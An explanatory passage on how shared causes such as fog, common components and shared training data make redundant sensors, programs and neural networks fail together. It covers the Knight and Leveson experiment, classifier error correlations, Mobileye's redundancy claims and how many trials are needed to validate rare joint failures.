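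Possenti and colleagues model fog with an extinction coefficient, σ, which describes how quickly fog absorbs and scatters light and so affects both cameras and laser scanners. Visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, or 3.912/σ. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 14% of its contrast for a camera. A laser pulse has to travel there and back, so its return has only 2% of its clear-air strength. This assumes that fog affects the laser and visible light equally, and Possenti and colleagues use the relation to set levels of severity, not to predict a scanner's range. Radar is much less affected by fog, so it complements a camera better in such weather than a laser scanner does.

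Weather can create a correlation even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose a camera and a scanner each miss 1% of objects in clear air and 20% in fog, with independent errors in each condition, and that fog is present 10% of the time. Each sensor then misses 2.9% of objects overall, so a tester who assumed independence would predict joint misses on 0.08%. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.41%

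This is nearly five times the prediction and corresponds to a φ of about 0.12. About 98% of the joint misses happen in fog. Testing each condition separately would give the right answer here, but only because the tester knows that fog is the common cause.

A part shared by two sensors sets a minimum for their joint failure rate. If two sensors each fail independently in one hour out of 1,000, both fail in about one hour out of a million. If they also share a power supply that fails in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in about 11 hours out of a million, and better sensors would hardly lower that rate.

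Training encoders together could raise or lower φ, so a tester can't infer dependence from the architecture alone. Modality dominance might reduce shared errors, because the slower branch learns mostly from clips the faster one gets wrong, but cross-attention can spread a fault from one stream to the other.

Few tests damage several sensors through one cause. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work gives compound faults little attention. One framework injects faults that share an environmental cause, and one benchmark adds noise to the camera and scanner together. Their own toolkit has 94 fault routines (41 for cameras, 27 for scanners and 26 for radar). It handles the three streams independently, but testers can set when each fault starts and stops, so they could schedule fog for the same frames in all three. The paper's combined faults, such as fog with a misaligned sensor, are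 combinations of entries in its own list, so they are plausible hazards with no measured frequency.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The method relies on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote without discussing the work with one another.

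Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had passed several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

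One pair of programs shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to a backup's value. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, was right on 99.9% of all inputs but failed on all 323 of those, so it could not have corrected any of version 8's failures. For this pair, φ is about 0.59.

About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. For example, when writing code to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 180 degrees but forgot that the angle could also be zero. Compilers and ordinary testing may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

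The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their studies. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming may still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some of them of inaccuracy.

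The result also applies to systems that only compare outputs. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap control, which runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ too much, and a Swedish railway system that turns signals red when its two programs disagree. Both systems respond well to a fault in one program, but two identical wrong outputs would pass the comparison.

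### Neural networks that err together

Neural networks learn from data, so two of them might be expected to make different mistakes if their data differ. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured φ for pairs of image classifiers on handwritten letters (EMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the starting weights:

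| Training data | φ, letters | Average accuracy, letters | φ, photographs | Average accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate for each network | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

Using separate data reduced the correlation between the networks' errors, while changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. For letters, a φ of 0.58 means that when one network is wrong, the other is right only about 38% of the time, compared with 90% overall.

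Adding more networks doesn't solve the problem. Five networks that were each right on about 91% of letters were all wrong on about 4% of them. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 6 letters in a million. Some of the letters they all got wrong may be ambiguous or mislabelled, in which case a better network would fail on them too. A wrong reference label is a shared cause of errors, because it makes every correct answer count as an error.

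Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the dependence during training, by adding a penalty when one network repeated the other's mistake. A moderate penalty reduced φ to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty reduced φ to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A low φ alone therefore doesn't show an improvement, since φ can also fall because the networks make more errors that they don't share.

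Errors were less correlated than in the letter tests when five networks each received a flat image of the same rotated three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average φ was about 0.24, but the task and the error rates also differed. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of digits. If their errors were independent, their individual accuracies of 70% to 82% would predict less than 0.1%.

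Of these results, this one comes closest to a test of separate sensors, but its conditions are still far from those on a road. The five "sensors" are projections of one clean digital object, so weather, lenses and power supplies can't affect them. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't directly apply to physically different sensors such as cameras, scanners and radars. A camera and a radar might have a much lower φ because they respond to different physical properties. Testing this would require each sensor's predictions before fusion and reference labels that come from neither sensor. The driving benchmarks described earlier measure how a fused detector performs when one sensor is bad, which doesn't show how often both sensors would err on the same object.

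Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions of a program with language models, because the cost that once discouraged N-version programming has fallen. But versions from one model share its training data and tendencies, so there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was for the versions written by Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers. Repeating the 1986 experiment with generated programs would test this directly and cost far less than the original.

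### Incidents, and attacks on two sensors

There is little evidence from real failures. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after a vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system, but they don't say whether sensors were involved. They also cite a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe at the time. These cases confirm that common causes can defeat redundancy in practice, but they don't show how often cameras and radars fail together.

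A crash involving a car with several sensors is hard to use as evidence that the sensors failed together, because one of them may have detected the obstacle correctly and the fusion step may have discarded its reading. Better fusion could fix that error, while a joint sensor failure would call for a different sensor. An investigation can distinguish the two only if the car recorded each sensor's output before fusion.

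*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 security paper cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), covers physical-world attacks on driving systems that fuse the two sensors. Unlike the digital attacks on KITTI, a physical attack doesn't require access to either data stream. A single object reflects both daylight and laser pulses, so its shape and surface affect both inputs.

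φ measured in ordinary driving cannot predict whether such an attack will succeed, because it describes how often errors happen to coincide, while an attacker searches for the cases in which they do. Two sensors could share almost no errors in a million ordinary scenes and still share a weakness that an attacker can find. A designer who wants to protect against such attacks needs a separate test in which the attacker may change everything that one object could change.

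### Testing two subsystems separately

Dependence between failures also affects how much testing a self-driving car needs. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and laser scanners. Each subsystem has to sense everything in the scene and build a complete model by itself, a design Mobileye calls *True Redundancy*. The company contrasts this with the common arrangement, in which each sensor covers some elements of the scene and the system combines them into a single model.

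Mobileye says on its safety page that this separation increases "independence", and that the probability of missing a critical object is therefore the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. The company estimates that validation would then take tens of thousands of hours of data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors before modelling the scene. In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, it adds that it can also validate later updates to one subsystem with much less data.

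An article carried by MacSurfer describes a calculation in which two subsystems that each make a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours should err together less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion hours. This assumes that the failures are independent, and according to the article, it's far from clear that they are.

The joint-error formula shows how much depends on it. Treat each hour as one trial, and let each subsystem fail in one hour out of 30,000:

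| φ | Both subsystems fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 225 million hours |
| 0.001 | 29 million hours |
| 0.01 | 3 million hours |
| 0.25 | 120,000 hours |

When the two failure rates are equal and small, φ is roughly the chance that the second subsystem fails in an hour when the first fails. A φ of 0.01 therefore means that one camera failure in a hundred coincides with a failure of the radar and scanners. Even this weak correlation makes joint failures 300 times as common as they would be if the two subsystems failed independently. The value of φ in the last row is close to the one for rotated digits and may not apply to rare failures of physically different sensors.

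The product also gives the rate of missed objects only if the car responds whenever either subsystem reports one. Under that rule, the false alarm rates add up, so two subsystems that each cause unnecessary braking once in 1,000 hours would together cause it about once in 500. If the car responds only when both report an object, false alarms become rarer, but the car misses an object whenever either subsystem does.

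Separate subsystems still have advantages. A developer can measure each one's errors, find which conditions cause them and replace one subsystem without retraining the other. Cameras and radar also have different physical weaknesses, which is a good reason to expect their errors to be less dependent than those of two networks that see the same image. But to justify the billion-hour figure, the developer would also have to show that φ is almost zero.

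### How many trials a rare joint failure needs

Suppose a tester runs 30,000 independent trials and sees no joint failure. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%

With no joint failures in 30,000 trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but can't claim that it is zero. In general, n trials without a joint failure bound the rate at about 3/n. The 2,000 clips on the earlier test sheet could bound it only at about 1 in 670. A single joint failure in the 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

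The trials also have to be independent. At 25 frames a second, a camera records 30,000 frames in 20 minutes, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that a car has to travel between 1 and 10 metres before a frame counts as new evidence. Even with that spacing, a thousand kilometres of driving on dry motorway provides no evidence about how the system performs in snow.

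Applied to the Mobileye figures, the rule requires about 2.7 billion hours without a joint failure to show directly that such failures happen less than once in 900 million hours. Showing that a single subsystem fails less than once in 30,000 hours takes about 90,000 failure-free hours, or 111,000 if the claims for both subsystems must hold together with 95% confidence. Validating the subsystems separately therefore takes far fewer hours, but it supports the joint figure only if they fail independently, which these tests don't check.

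Checking independence eliminates the saving in test time. For the product to be roughly right, the radar and scanners should fail in no more than about one in 30,000 of the hours when the cameras fail. To confirm this by the same rule, the tester would need about 90,000 camera failures with no joint failure. Camera failures occur once in 30,000 hours, so collecting that many would take 2.7 billion hours, the same as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the margin of error of a measured correlation.

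By their estimates for fatal accidents in Germany, a direct test of a car's perception needs about 1.5 trillion labelled frames in the most favourable case. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, which is difficult but conceivable. With a φ of 0.01, the number rises to about 37 billion.

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

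It is much easier to detect strong dependence than to prove near-independence. In the example with 1,000 clips, the sound was wrong on 60% of the 200 clips that the picture got wrong, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 30%. A tester can get such a result sooner by collecting cases that one input gets wrong, such as camera misses in fog, and testing the other input on only those cases. If the second input fails on many of them, the designer knows that the backup is weak where the system most needs it, and can look for the common cause.
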